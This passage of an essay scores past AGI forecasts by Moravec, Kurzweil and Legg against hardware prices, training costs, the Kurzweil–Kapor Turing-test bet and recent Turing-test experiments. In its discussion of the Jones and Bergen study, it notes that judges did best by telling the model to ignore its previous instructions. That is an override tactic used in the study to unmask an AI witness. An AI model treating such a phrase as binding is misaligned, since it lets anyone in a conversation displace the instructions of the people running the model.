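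A good reply to Yudkowsky is that his first two factors are connected. People learn how to build AI partly by running experiments, and they can run more of them when computing is cheap. Moravec expected this in the 1970s, when he imagined evolving the algorithms on his giant computer as it grew. Neural networks later developed roughly this way, since researchers could not test them at scale until they could afford enough computing. Someone who saw in 1998 that computing was holding AI back had a good reason to expect faster progress once computing became cheap.

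That reason doesn't single out a particular computing speed at which AGI appears, so Yudkowsky is right that the crossing point on Moravec's graph was no special reason to expect AGI at that date. But he goes too far when he says that ignorance of any one factor invalidates the whole prediction. Such ignorance widens the range of reasonable dates, but a forecaster can still know that the 2020s are much more likely than the 1990s.

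### What $1,000 buys now

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card for video games, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $999 and performs about 56 trillion operations per second, a little more than half of what he thought was needed. The RTX 5090, at a list price of $1,999, performs about 105 trillion. US prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so the RTX 5090 costs about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. Going from 100 MIPS to 56 trillion operations per second for $1,000 took about 19 doublings in 27 years, or one every 17 months. That is slower than the yearly doubling he thought he saw, but fast enough to fit his forecast of the 2020s.

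Graphics cards reach these speeds only when they perform the same operation on a great many numbers at once, whereas Moravec had general-purpose computers in mind. A good ordinary processor has perhaps 16 cores, each completing about four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles a second. That makes 320,000 MIPS, which is about 300 times too slow. But the graphics card is the fairer comparison for judging AI, because neural networks consist almost entirely of the arithmetic it does well.

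The other qualification is memory. Moravec had noticed that well-balanced computers have about a megabyte of memory for every MIPS, and he estimated that the brain's connections store about 100 million megabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes of fast memory, so a buyer in the 2020s gets the speed Moravec estimated for the brain but only about one three-thousandth of the memory.

His 1988 forecast was too cautious by the same measure, since a $699 graphics card passed 10 trillion operations per second in 2017, thirteen years before his deadline. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls that forecast "remarkably accurate", which is fair about the trend but too generous about the year.

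### The cost of training

Moravec predicted when a computer would be fast enough to run a finished mind. The computing power needed to run a system (run-time compute) differs from the total computation used to produce it (training compute), which is enormous in modern AI.

Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second is more than enough to run a large language model. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and needs about two operations per weight to produce each fragment of a word, or about 350 billion operations. A machine running at Moravec's figure, with enough memory to hold the weights, could produce nearly 300 fragments a second, much faster than anyone talks.

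Training is another matter. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but the usual outside estimate is 2×10²⁵ operations, or FLOP. On Moravec's machine this would take

2×10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 2×10¹¹ seconds, or about 6,300 years

A person learns to talk in a few years with a brain that, by Moravec's estimate, runs at the same speed. Either his estimate is much too low or people learn far more efficiently than GPT-4 did, perhaps because evolution had already built some of the needed abilities into the brain.

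Moravec did see that training would need bigger machines. In the 1998 paper he noted that an animal has to learn everything for itself, while a robot can copy what another robot has learned. He therefore expected factories to have supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's computer, that would process large sets of examples and distil the results into programs for many cheaper machines. AI companies now do much the same, and few other forecasters of the 1990s described it so clearly. But he underestimated how much computing power training would need. His factory computer would take more than six years to train GPT-4, and finishing in three months would require the power of about 25,000 of his robots' computers. He also left the factory computer out of his date, which depends only on the price of the robot's own computer.

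### "Those silly ideas" down the corridor

Moravec left public life in the early 2000s to build industrial robots and gave no interviews for many years. In April 2026 Moravec, who has a disease that weakens his muscles, let the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans visit him at his retirement community in Pennsylvania. *New York* magazine published the profile in July. According to Infobae's Spanish-language account, Kagan-Kans asked whether the 1988 forecast still held, and Moravec answered that things were more or less on track and would not take much longer.

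Moravec admitted he had been wrong about how AI would work. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people designed for particular abilities, with rules about what the machine could and could not do. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton was developing neural networks at Carnegie Mellon, on the same corridor as Moravec's office, and Moravec thought they were a dead end. He compared them to a cargo cult, Huxiu reports in Chinese, in which people build a control tower out of bamboo and hope that aeroplanes will land. Imitating the brain's connections without understanding them seemed no more promising to him. He was amazed when ChatGPT could hold a humanlike conversation.

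Kagan-Kans noticed that critics had used the same reasoning against Moravec, who had also copied one feature of the brain, its speed, without knowing how the brain uses it. Moravec attributed his success partly to luck.

The modules he had in mind were less hand-made than this suggests. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, written in 1995, he expected learning programs on supercomputers to develop the modules that let a robot recognise and grasp things. Three years later he observed that programs for reading text had started with hand-designed features and ended up learning almost everything from examples. He expected learning to become steadily more important as computers got faster, because programs were gaining more adjustable numbers than programmers could set. He was right that machines would learn most of their content, but wrong to think that people would still design the overall structure,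 and wrong about the particular method, which he could have seen where he worked.

He also expected abilities to appear in a different order than they have. *The Age of Robots*, a 1993 essay, describes robotics as imitating the evolution of animal minds, with researchers adding a few abilities at a time. Robots would move and see like animals first and reason like people last. Instead, language models write programs and prove theorems while household robots still struggle with laundry. This fits Moravec's paradox, his own observation that abstract reasoning is easier for computers than the perception and movement a one-year-old manages without effort. In planning for robots first, he ignored the obvious consequence that a machine without a body might learn to reason long before robots were any good.

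### Would the date have moved?

Moravec derived his date from three premises: his estimate of the brain's computing power, the falling price of computing, and the rule that AI had to wait until a brain's worth of computing cost $1,000. The calculation did not depend on the designed modules. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, he named the soaring performance of mass-produced computers as the single best reason for his optimism. Unlike Goertzel, Moravec did not base his date on a design, so his mistake about neural networks does not automatically invalidate it.

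The price trend held, but nobody can yet check Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, because nobody knows how little computing power a human-level mind needs. His rule about $1,000 failed badly. He could not see why anyone would spend $20 million on a single artificial person. He had described how to copy a trained mind cheaply, but he didn't conclude that the first copy would be worth a fortune. A trained model can serve millions of customers at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

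His calculation left out training, which made his date too early, and assumed that developers would spend very little, which made it too late. The table corrects each error, starting from his figures for 1998. The target is to complete GPT-4's training in three months. Each row gives an earlier year, for computing power per dollar doubling every year, and a later year, for doubling every 18 months.

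| Premises | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Moravec's own: a brain's speed for $1,000 | 2018–2028 |
| Training added, on a factory computer 1,000 times as powerful and as expensive | 2023–2035 |
| Spending raised to tens of millions of dollars, without training | 2003–2006 |
| Both corrections | 2018–2027 |

The two errors almost exactly cancel, as correcting one at a time shows. Yourgrau and Mandelstam suspected the same pattern in Sommerfeld's formula. Moravec therefore deserves less credit for hitting the 2020s than the accuracy of the date suggests. He still deserves a good deal, because the price trend, his best-supported premise, accounts for most of the result in every row. Someone who ignored it, as McCarthy did, would have had no reason to prefer the 2020s to the 1970s.

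The corrected date is also for GPT-4, which few people call AGI. If AGI takes 1,000 times as much training as GPT-4, the last row becomes 2028 to 2042 at the same level of spending. Moravec could not have known the right multiple in 1998, and researchers still don't know it.

Moravec expected the machine itself, as opposed to its hardware, in about 2040. If Jensen Huang is right that AGI came in 2026, that date was about fourteen years too late, though Moravec is known for forecasting too early. But the robots he described would match people in body as well as mind, and no robot does that yet, so by his own definition the forecast is still open.

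## Ray Kurzweil's forecast of 2029

Ray Kurzweil used the same kind of graph as Moravec but added a date for the software. His early inventions included machines that read printed text aloud. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he says he began to study how fast technologies improve after noticing that technology companies often fail because their products arrive at the wrong time. He set out his case for 2029 in two books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

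### Computing power

In 1999 Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed by counting its connections:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second

This estimate is 200 times Moravec's. In 2005 Kurzweil thought 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to reproduce what the brain does, as opposed to copying a particular person's brain. Nobody can check either number yet.

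To get a date for the hardware, he started from chips made for running neural networks. In 1997, $2,000 worth of them could do about 2 billion connection calculations a second. He assumed that this would double every year, which gives 23 doublings by 2020:

2×10⁹ × 2²³ ≈ 1.7×10¹⁶

A yearly doubling was faster than the historical average, but Kurzweil believed that the rate of growth was increasing. He estimated that computing power per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the end. He called this the law of accelerating returns. He also applied it to the evolution of life, with little support from biologists, but his date for AGI depends only on the part about computers.

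| Milestone | Kurzweil's date | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A supercomputer with the brain's speed | About 2010 | Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2011 |
| The same speed for about $1,000 | 2019 or 2020 | Still out of reach in 2025 |
| Software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Neuroscientists have no such models |
| A computer that passes the Turing test | By the end of 2029 | Disputed |

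Kurzweil's date for the supercomputer was close, but the personal computer is late, and how late depends on what counts as a calculation. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, compared his figure with an Apple desktop computer costing more than $10,000 and found the computer about 1,000 times too slow. But that computer was a poor way to buy computing power. Five of Nvidia's best gaming cards cost about $6,000 in 2019, roughly the inflation-adjusted price Kurzweil had named in one chapter, and were about 300 times too slow.

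By 2025 the gap had narrowed. The RTX 5090, which costs about $1,000 in 1999 dollars, is about 190 times too slow to match Kurzweil's 1999 estimate at ordinary precision. Nvidia also advertises a speed of 3,352 trillion operations a second, using very short numbers and skipping zeros, which neural networks often tolerate. At that speed the card is only six times too slow. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 17 months, as it has since the late 1990s, a card at that price will match the estimate in about 2028 by the advertised measure and 2035 at ordinary precision. On that projection, his hardware date was 8 to 16 years too early, because growth stayed exponential but did not accelerate.

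### Scanning the brain

Moravec had assumed that the software would be ready in time. Kurzweil argued that it would be, because scientists would scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out how each region processes information, and write programs that do the same. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his 2005 book claimed that the resolution of brain scanning and the amount of brain data were both doubling every year. Kurzweil thought that models of the brain followed closely behind the data, so they should improve exponentially too.

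The last step is the weak one, because a detailed picture of a brain does not explain how it works. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons, but they still cannot fully reproduce the worm's behaviour in a computer.

The mapping has also been slow. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The number of neurons mapped had doubled nearly nine times in the 38 years between the worm and the fly, or once every 4.3 years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which would take another 19 doublings. At the same pace, researchers would finish mapping one around 2107. Two points make a very rough trend, and better microscopes could speed up the mapping a great deal. But even if the number of neurons doubled every year from 2024, the map would not be ready until about 2043.

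Brain scans did not supply the algorithms of the 2020s either. Some older ideas in deep learning came from neuroscience. Kunihiko Fukushima, for example, based a layered network for recognising images on what experimenters had learned from electrodes in the visual cortex of cats. But the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from engineers at Google who were trying to improve machine translation.

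### What he wrote about neural networks

Kurzweil expected machine learning to play a part as well as copied brains. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* recommends neural networks and programs that evolve by trial and error, and its calculation of the hardware date assumes neural-network chips. In its description of 2019, most of the world's computing power goes to "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms". Kurzweil expected what scientists learned from scanning brains to improve "the design of machine-based neural nets".

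Kurzweil was wrong about genetic algorithms, which remain a minor technique, and too early in his prediction about neural networks, since most computers in 2019 were doing other work. But large data centres now exist mainly to run neural networks, which few people expected in 1999.

Kurzweil also described computers in 2029 that had read everything people had written. He expected scientists to build a machine that could understand language before it read all this text. Language models instead started from random weights and acquired their understanding by reading. His book discussed neural networks, chips and the body of written text, but he did not see that training on the text could provide most of what he expected to get from brain scans.

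### His predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book contains dozens of predictions for 2009 and 2019, so his method can be judged before 2029. Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written the study of AI predictions discussed earlier, split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who received them in random order and rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. Predictions that came true by 2011 still counted. The volunteers made 531 judgements, and one of them graded all 172 statements.

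*Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's account of the results, also gives the verdicts of a second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 34 graders making 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the share of each verdict.

| Predictions | Graders | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
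| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| For 2009 | Youtopia's volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| For 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | Most of the rest "partially correct" |
| For 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Youtopia's result deserves less weight because its volunteers did not grade in random order. Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of them correct or essentially correct. The size of the disagreement suggests that he is a poor judge of his own record. Because he thinks most of his predictions were right, he has little reason to correct his method.

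Some of the gap comes from how people count predictions. Readers of Armstrong's results pointed to a prediction that "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list treats this as two statements. One grader marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half credit for predicting that local roads would not change. Elsewhere, several statements depend on one technology, so if it doesn't arrive, they are all false.

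Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, since the predictions were specific and did not have yes-or-no answers. When a reader asked what the chance rate was, Armstrong had only a subjective impression. Nobody had asked other people in 1999 to predict the same things, so the record cannot show how much better Kurzweil did than an ordinary well-informed person.

Kurzweil seems to have been best at predicting what cheaper computing would make possible and worst at predicting what people would build and wear. Five of his predictions for 2019 were rated completely false by everyone who graded them. All five concerned virtual reality or three-dimensional calls, such as phone calls so lifelike that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room. He was also wrong that carbon nanotubes would replace silicon chips. His predictions about software did better. One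 reader noted that speech recognition and translation apps had become good enough for everyday use only a few years before 2019, and that nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the performance of 1999 programs.

### Ten years late or half as fast?

Some readers suggested that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019, and that he is right about what will happen but ten years early. Another possibility is that everything takes twice as long as he expects. Both explanations fit a prediction for 2009 that came true in 2019, but they imply different dates for AGI. A ten-year delay moves his forecast from 2029 to 2039, while doubling the 30 years from 1999 moves it to 2059.

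Armstrong's volunteers did not grade the 2009 set again in 2019, so the suggestion is still only an impression. It also overstates the effect of time passing. In 2020 a pandemic moved most meetings and most teaching online, which briefly made two of the failed predictions for 2019 come true, but most people later went back to their classrooms.

Kurzweil's predictions about AI were off by different amounts of time. He expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did it in 1997. He predicted that people would begin to have relationships with artificial companions in 2019, and this happened on a large scale within about five years of that date. He also expected widespread reports by 2019 of computers passing versions of the Turing test that experts would not accept, which describes the situation in 2025 quite well. There is no good reason to expect the same six-year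 delay for AGI, which would move his forecast from 2029 to 2035.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil publicly bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1*, the page that records the bet, gives the stakes as $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor argued that people learn from having bodies and feelings, and that a machine cannot get this experience from books. He also doubted that a machine would paint a picture that could fool a human judge, which image generators could do twenty years later.

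Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people cannot tell it from a human in a typed conversation. He left out most of the practical details, so *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) set out rules. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person they agree on picks three judges and three human contestants whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours per trial. Everybody may lie about who they are.

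The computer then has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the people.

A computer can fail the second condition even if two judges call it human. Suppose the judges give it ranks of 2, 3 and 1, and the first two call it human. If the people's median ranks are 4, 3 and 2, the computer's median of 2 matches only one of them, and it fails.

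Even a perfect imitator would often fail. If the judges can only guess, and each names the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine, the computer passes a trial 56% of the time. The rules call for at least three trials in a session but do not say how many the computer must pass. A perfect imitator has a 92% chance of passing at least one trial out of three and an 18% chance of passing all three. The committee may therefore have to decide the bet by setting the required number of passes.

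Kurzweil has been strict about easier tests. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil published a transcript to show how bad the chatbot was, and that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

### Turing tests in 2025 and 2026

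The claims made since 2025 are much better. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and a computer at the same time, and then say which was the person. The participants, 126 students and 158 people paid to take part online, played 1,023 games. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full account.

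Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%. Both models were told to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When they were told only that they were in a Turing test and should seem human, GPT-4.5 won 36% and LLaMa 38%. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, won 23%, which shows that most judges could spot a bad imitation.

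One objection was that five minutes is too short. Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of 15 minutes each, replacing GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The extra time did not help the judges pick out the two newer models.

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a Turing test in Finnish, expecting the model to fail (*Cultural Competence in Context*). They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions, so its success depended less on a researcher's skill in writing them. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but they were right in only 2 of the 23 rounds where they cited it.

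| | Kapor bet | Jones and Bergen | Segersven and Henttonen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Two hours with each candidate | 5 or 15 minutes with both at once | 30 to 100 minutes |
| Judges | Three, picked by a committee | Students and paid online participants | 36 people from a university's list |
| Opponents | Three people | One person | One person |
| Standard | Fool two judges and match two people's ranks | Judges do no better than chance | Judges do no better than chance |

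Judges in the Finnish games asked only about five questions each, though the games look close in length to the bet's two hours. The judges were also answering another player's questions in the same session. The Finnish sample is small, and its result is compatible with judges who are right about two times in three. In the 15-minute games, a conversation typically had 22 messages. Two hours at that pace would produce about 176, giving a judge many more chances to catch a contradiction.

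The bet's judges will probably be better too. Jones and Bergen found that judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. A committee that includes Kapor can choose judges who will use these tactics. But Kurzweil can bring a model trained to pose as a person, whereas these experiments used general-purpose models from OpenAI and Meta.

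Machines did less well in other recent tests. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged one another. The participants sometimes took models for people but could still recognise some human traits. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model could use the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear.

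None of these experiments settles the bet, because none followed its rules. Forecasters on Metaculus still expect Kurzweil to win. In October 2025 they gave an 85% chance of a yes to Barnett's question *Longbets series by 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test* (2020). That seems reasonable given how quickly the models have improved, though the uncertainty about the number of trials is a good reason not to go much higher.

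Winning the bet would not prove that AGI exists. Only 12% of the five-minute games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and judges were often right when they decided that a witness who didn't know something was the human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, because machines already answer many questions better than people. A computer could win the bet by being pleasant to talk to for two hours, even if it couldn't do most jobs, and one that could do every job could lose because it seemed too clever.

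### Where the year 2029 came from

Kurzweil kept his 2029 date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) and named memory for context, common sense and social understanding as the main things AI still lacked. In an interview with the *Guardian* that June, he allowed that AI might need a few years beyond 2029 to match the best people at a few skills, such as writing prize-winning screenplays. This qualification is sensible, but it makes the forecast harder to prove wrong.

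Kurzweil kept his forecast of 2029 while changing the premises behind it, so it is hard to tell which premise produced the date. In 1999 he expected about $1,000 to buy as much computing power as a human brain by 2019 or 2020. In a 2001 essay he moved this to 2023, but a year later he still bet on 2029. In 2005 he halved his estimate of the brain's speed, returned the hardware date to about 2020, and added a date for the software, but still forecast 2029. The layout of his 1999 book may explain the year better than any calculation. The book describes the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and 2029 is the first of these years after he expected the hardware.

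The remaining part of Kurzweil's forecast is his judgement that the software would take about ten years longer than the cheap hardware. Keeping that gap and correcting the price of computing gives 2038 to 2045. But AI companies did not have to wait for a $1,000 machine, as Moravec's case also showed. Counting ten years from the first supercomputer of the required speed gives 2021. Kurzweil's date of 2029 lies between these estimates because he expected prices to fall faster than they did but underestimated how much companies would spend.

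Correcting the premise about brain scanning weakens the forecast more. If the software required a map of the human brain, 2029 would be at least 14 years too early, even if the mapping rate doubled every year. The date is still possible only if learning from data replaces scanning, and Kurzweil never calculated how much computing power that learning would take. He deserves credit for predicting in 1999 that cheap computing would make neural networks powerful, but he had much less basis for the ten years he allowed for the software.

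## Shane Legg's forecast from compute and learning

Shane Legg's forecast is much easier to score than Kurzweil's because Legg published a mode, a mean and a 90% range, while Kurzweil named a year without giving a probability range. According to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, Legg became interested in AGI in 2001, when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He accepted its claims that computing power and the world's supply of data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. Moravec did not account for data when he forecast a date, although a network that learns from examples needs data as much as it needs chips.

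By the end of 2009 Legg had a doctorate in the theory of machine intelligence and was studying neuroscience at the Gatsby Unit, a research centre at University College London. He reviewed his predictions on his blog every year. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, wrote that for the past ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. After trying to quantify his beliefs more carefully, he still put the most likely year (the mode) at about 2025, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036.

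Legg predicted the same year for a decade, so the habit of always placing AGI about 20 years away doesn't explain his date well. But his date may have come partly from Kurzweil, in which case their forecasts are not fully independent evidence.

### The curve behind 2025 and 2028

When Legg repeated the forecast on the last day of 2011, he described it as a log-normal distribution and assumed that nothing as drastic as a nuclear war would happen first. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve, so the forecast has a long tail of late dates and its mean is later than its mode.

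The mode and the mean determine the whole curve. Counting from January 2010, the mode is 15 years and the mean is 18. If μ is the average of the logarithm and σ is its standard deviation, then

mode = e^(μ − σ²) = 15

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 18

Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35. The median is e^μ:

15 × 1.2^(2/3) = 16.9 years

That is December 2026. Cutting 5% off each end of the curve leaves a range from about 2019 to 2040, later at both ends than Legg's range of 2018 to 2036. He may have instead used the shortest period that contains 90% of the curve, as statisticians often do. That period runs from early 2018 to the middle of 2037, which is close to his range.

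About half of Legg's probability therefore lies before the end of 2026. If AGI has not arrived by then, his log score is ln 0.50 = −0.69. If Jensen Huang is right that it has already arrived, the score is the same, so Legg did no better than a coin toss. Taking "2025" and "2028" to mean the middle of those years lowers that probability to 47%, which changes the score little. His forecast looks better or worse over longer periods.

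| When AGI arrives | Probability on Legg's curve | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020s | 62% | −0.48 |
| 2030s | 27% | −1.32 |
| 2040 or later | 5% | −2.98 |

If AGI comes in the 2020s, Legg's 62% will score ln(0.62 ÷ 0.36) = 0.54 higher than the baseline of 36%, which is the share of people who habitually named such a date. It will score 1.13 higher than the rough 20% implied by the AGI-09 poll. If AGI comes around 2050, Legg will score very badly.

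### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, raised this danger in the first comment under the post. He doubted that most people as clever and well informed as Legg would choose similar dates. If they wouldn't, Legg needed a good explanation for the disagreement before he put 90% on a window of 18 years.

Legg replied that very few people followed all three of theoretical neuroscience, AGI and the growth of computing. The few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Most of the AGI researchers he knew also kept the subject out of their papers because they feared colleagues would think they were cranks, so their opinions were hard to count.

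Shulman then named a counterexample, Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who knew both AI and neuroscience and strongly disagreed with Legg's estimates. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right," and added that Tenenbaum came from cognitive science, which Legg thought unlikely to help with AGI. Shulman asked Legg how much cognitive science he had read, and Legg said not a lot.

Shulman had the stronger argument. Legg had only a weak reason to trust his own view over Tenenbaum's, and it didn't justify giving so little weight to the chance that Tenenbaum was right. Suppose Legg had averaged his forecast with the AGI-09 poll, which gave a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040. His probability for the 2020s would fall from 62% to 41%, which would lower his score (the natural log of the probability he gave to the outcome) by 0.41 if AGI arrives then. His probability for 2040 or later would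 rise from 5% to about 28%, which would raise his score by 1.69 if AGI is that late.

Legg hedged once, in a 2011 interview about the risks of AI, when he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of existing by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His 2009 curve reached 90% in 2036, about 14 years earlier. But at the end of 2011 he wrote that he was leaving his forecast unchanged.

### "50% by 2028"

News reports usually give Legg's old forecast as a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. That figure appears in the 2011 interview, but IT之家, for example, says he announced it on his blog at the end of 2011. On the blog, he gave 2028 as the mean, and on his curve the chance of AGI by the end of that year is 63%.

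Legg has used the retold version himself, and its meaning has changed with repetition. If a person expects AGI within a range of years and it has still not arrived, the probability they give to its arriving in the next two or three years should change with each update. The table shows what the 2009 curve implies for the end of 2028, given that AGI has not yet arrived.

| Date | Chance by the end of 2028 on the 2009 curve | Legg's stated chance by 2028 |
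| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 49% | 50% |
| December 2025 | 35% | 50% |
| September 2026 | 28% | 50% |
| November 2026 | 26% | 65% |

In 2023 the 50% matched his old forecast almost exactly. In September 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that he was still "comfortable" with it, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Keeping the same estimate meant he was by then much more optimistic about the next two years than his younger self would have been. Inc. Russia connects his later increase to 65% with a run of scientific results, including the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis and an 83-page paper on quantum gravity that a physicist wrote with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists are still debating the paper.

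Legg may also now be forecasting something easier to achieve. In 2009 he was forecasting "roughly human level AGI". When Patel asked him how to measure progress in the October 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically do. In his proposed test, researchers assemble a wide range of tasks, and if the machine matches people on all of them, they try hard to find one where it does worse. If they can't, he would call it an AGI. He mentioned understanding streaming video and remembering recent episodes as abilities that the usual benchmarks did not measure.

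He later divided the goal into stages, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers everything human minds can do, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years later. The 50% and 65% figures are for minimal AGI. If full AGI is the fairer reading of "roughly human level", minimal AGI in 2028 would put its arrival between 2031 and 2034. His 2009 curve gave a 27% chance of arrival in that decade.

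These stages also assume that a machine does ordinary things before exceptional ones. If the Riemann proof holds, Claude has done something that few mathematicians could do, yet Google DeepMind thinks current systems still fall short of ordinary human ability. The launch essay of its new institute, which Legg co-directs, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the essay acknowledges that today's systems fail at some basic tasks and predicts that those gaps will close soon. Any such gap is a failure under Legg's own test, so he was consistent when he said that month that it was premature to announce AGI.

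Legg also predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny human-level AGI when it came, but he deserves no credit for this, because sceptics would deny a false claim of AGI as well as a true one. People are certainly arguing about whether it has come. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk announced the arrival of superintelligence on 22 November 2026, and that Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself everywhere.

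### A billion billion operations by 2020

Legg's 2009 argument had two parts, computing power and algorithms. For computing power, he plotted the speeds of the world's fastest supercomputers over 50 years and predicted they would reach about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second by 2020. People had told him in 1990, and again in 2000, that such growth could not last another decade.

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations, the measure Legg used. The leader in November 2009 was Jaguar, an American machine that ran at 1.76×10¹⁵ operations per second. Legg therefore expected speeds to rise about 570 times in 11 years, doubling every 14 months. They doubled about every 17 months, and the leader in November 2020, Japan's Fugaku, ran at 4.4×10¹⁷, a little under half of the 10¹⁸ he had predicted. Fugaku did pass 10¹⁸ that year on a different test, which allowed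 less precise arithmetic that is adequate for neural networks. The American machine Frontier passed 10¹⁸ on the TOP500 measure in June 2022, so Legg was about a year and a half late, which is very good for an 11-year forecast.

He also expected 10²⁰ operations a second before 2030, even if growth slowed. By the TOP500 measure that now looks unlikely, because the leader in November 2025, El Capitan, had reached only 1.8×10¹⁸. AI companies have roughly reached it if low-precision operations are counted. In 2024 Musk's company xAI opened a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia graphics chips, each capable of nearly 10¹⁵ such operations a second, or almost 10²⁰ together. Legg's success here was partly luck, because he extrapolated from a graph of government supercomputers, whereas xAI reached the number by spending billions of dollars on one machine for AI.

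His remarks on graphics cards were more perceptive. He had seen that a PC with two of the best cards could do about 10¹³ operations a second, and had read that weaker cards trained neural networks about 100 times faster than an ordinary processor did. Less than three years later, two such cards were enough to train the network that won the ImageNet contest.

A reader of the post objected that the brain runs on about 30 watts, so computer hardware must be taking the wrong approach. Legg answered that a chip's energy use rises with the square of its clock speed. Cutting the speed to a tenth lets a designer run 100 times as many cores on the same energy and do ten times as much work, if the work can be divided into many small pieces. The brain does this with slow neurons, and graphics cards were moving toward the same design.

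Legg concluded from this that computing power would probably no longer prevent AGI, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. He did not name a computing speed at which AGI would appear, so he avoided Yudkowsky's complaint about Moravec's graph. He thought more computing would let researchers search for algorithms faster and use less efficient ones. With the second point he anticipated scaling, though he did not suggest that making a known algorithm bigger might be most of what was needed.

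### Reinforcement learning and a substitute for cortex

Legg thought that the brain looked like a sensible design for an AGI, with a reinforcement learning system and the cortex as its two main parts. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, builds up a picture of the world.

He believed that neuroscientists already had a fairly good idea of the first. Their leading theory was temporal difference learning, in which an animal learns from surprises:

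surprise = reward + value of the new situation − value of the old one

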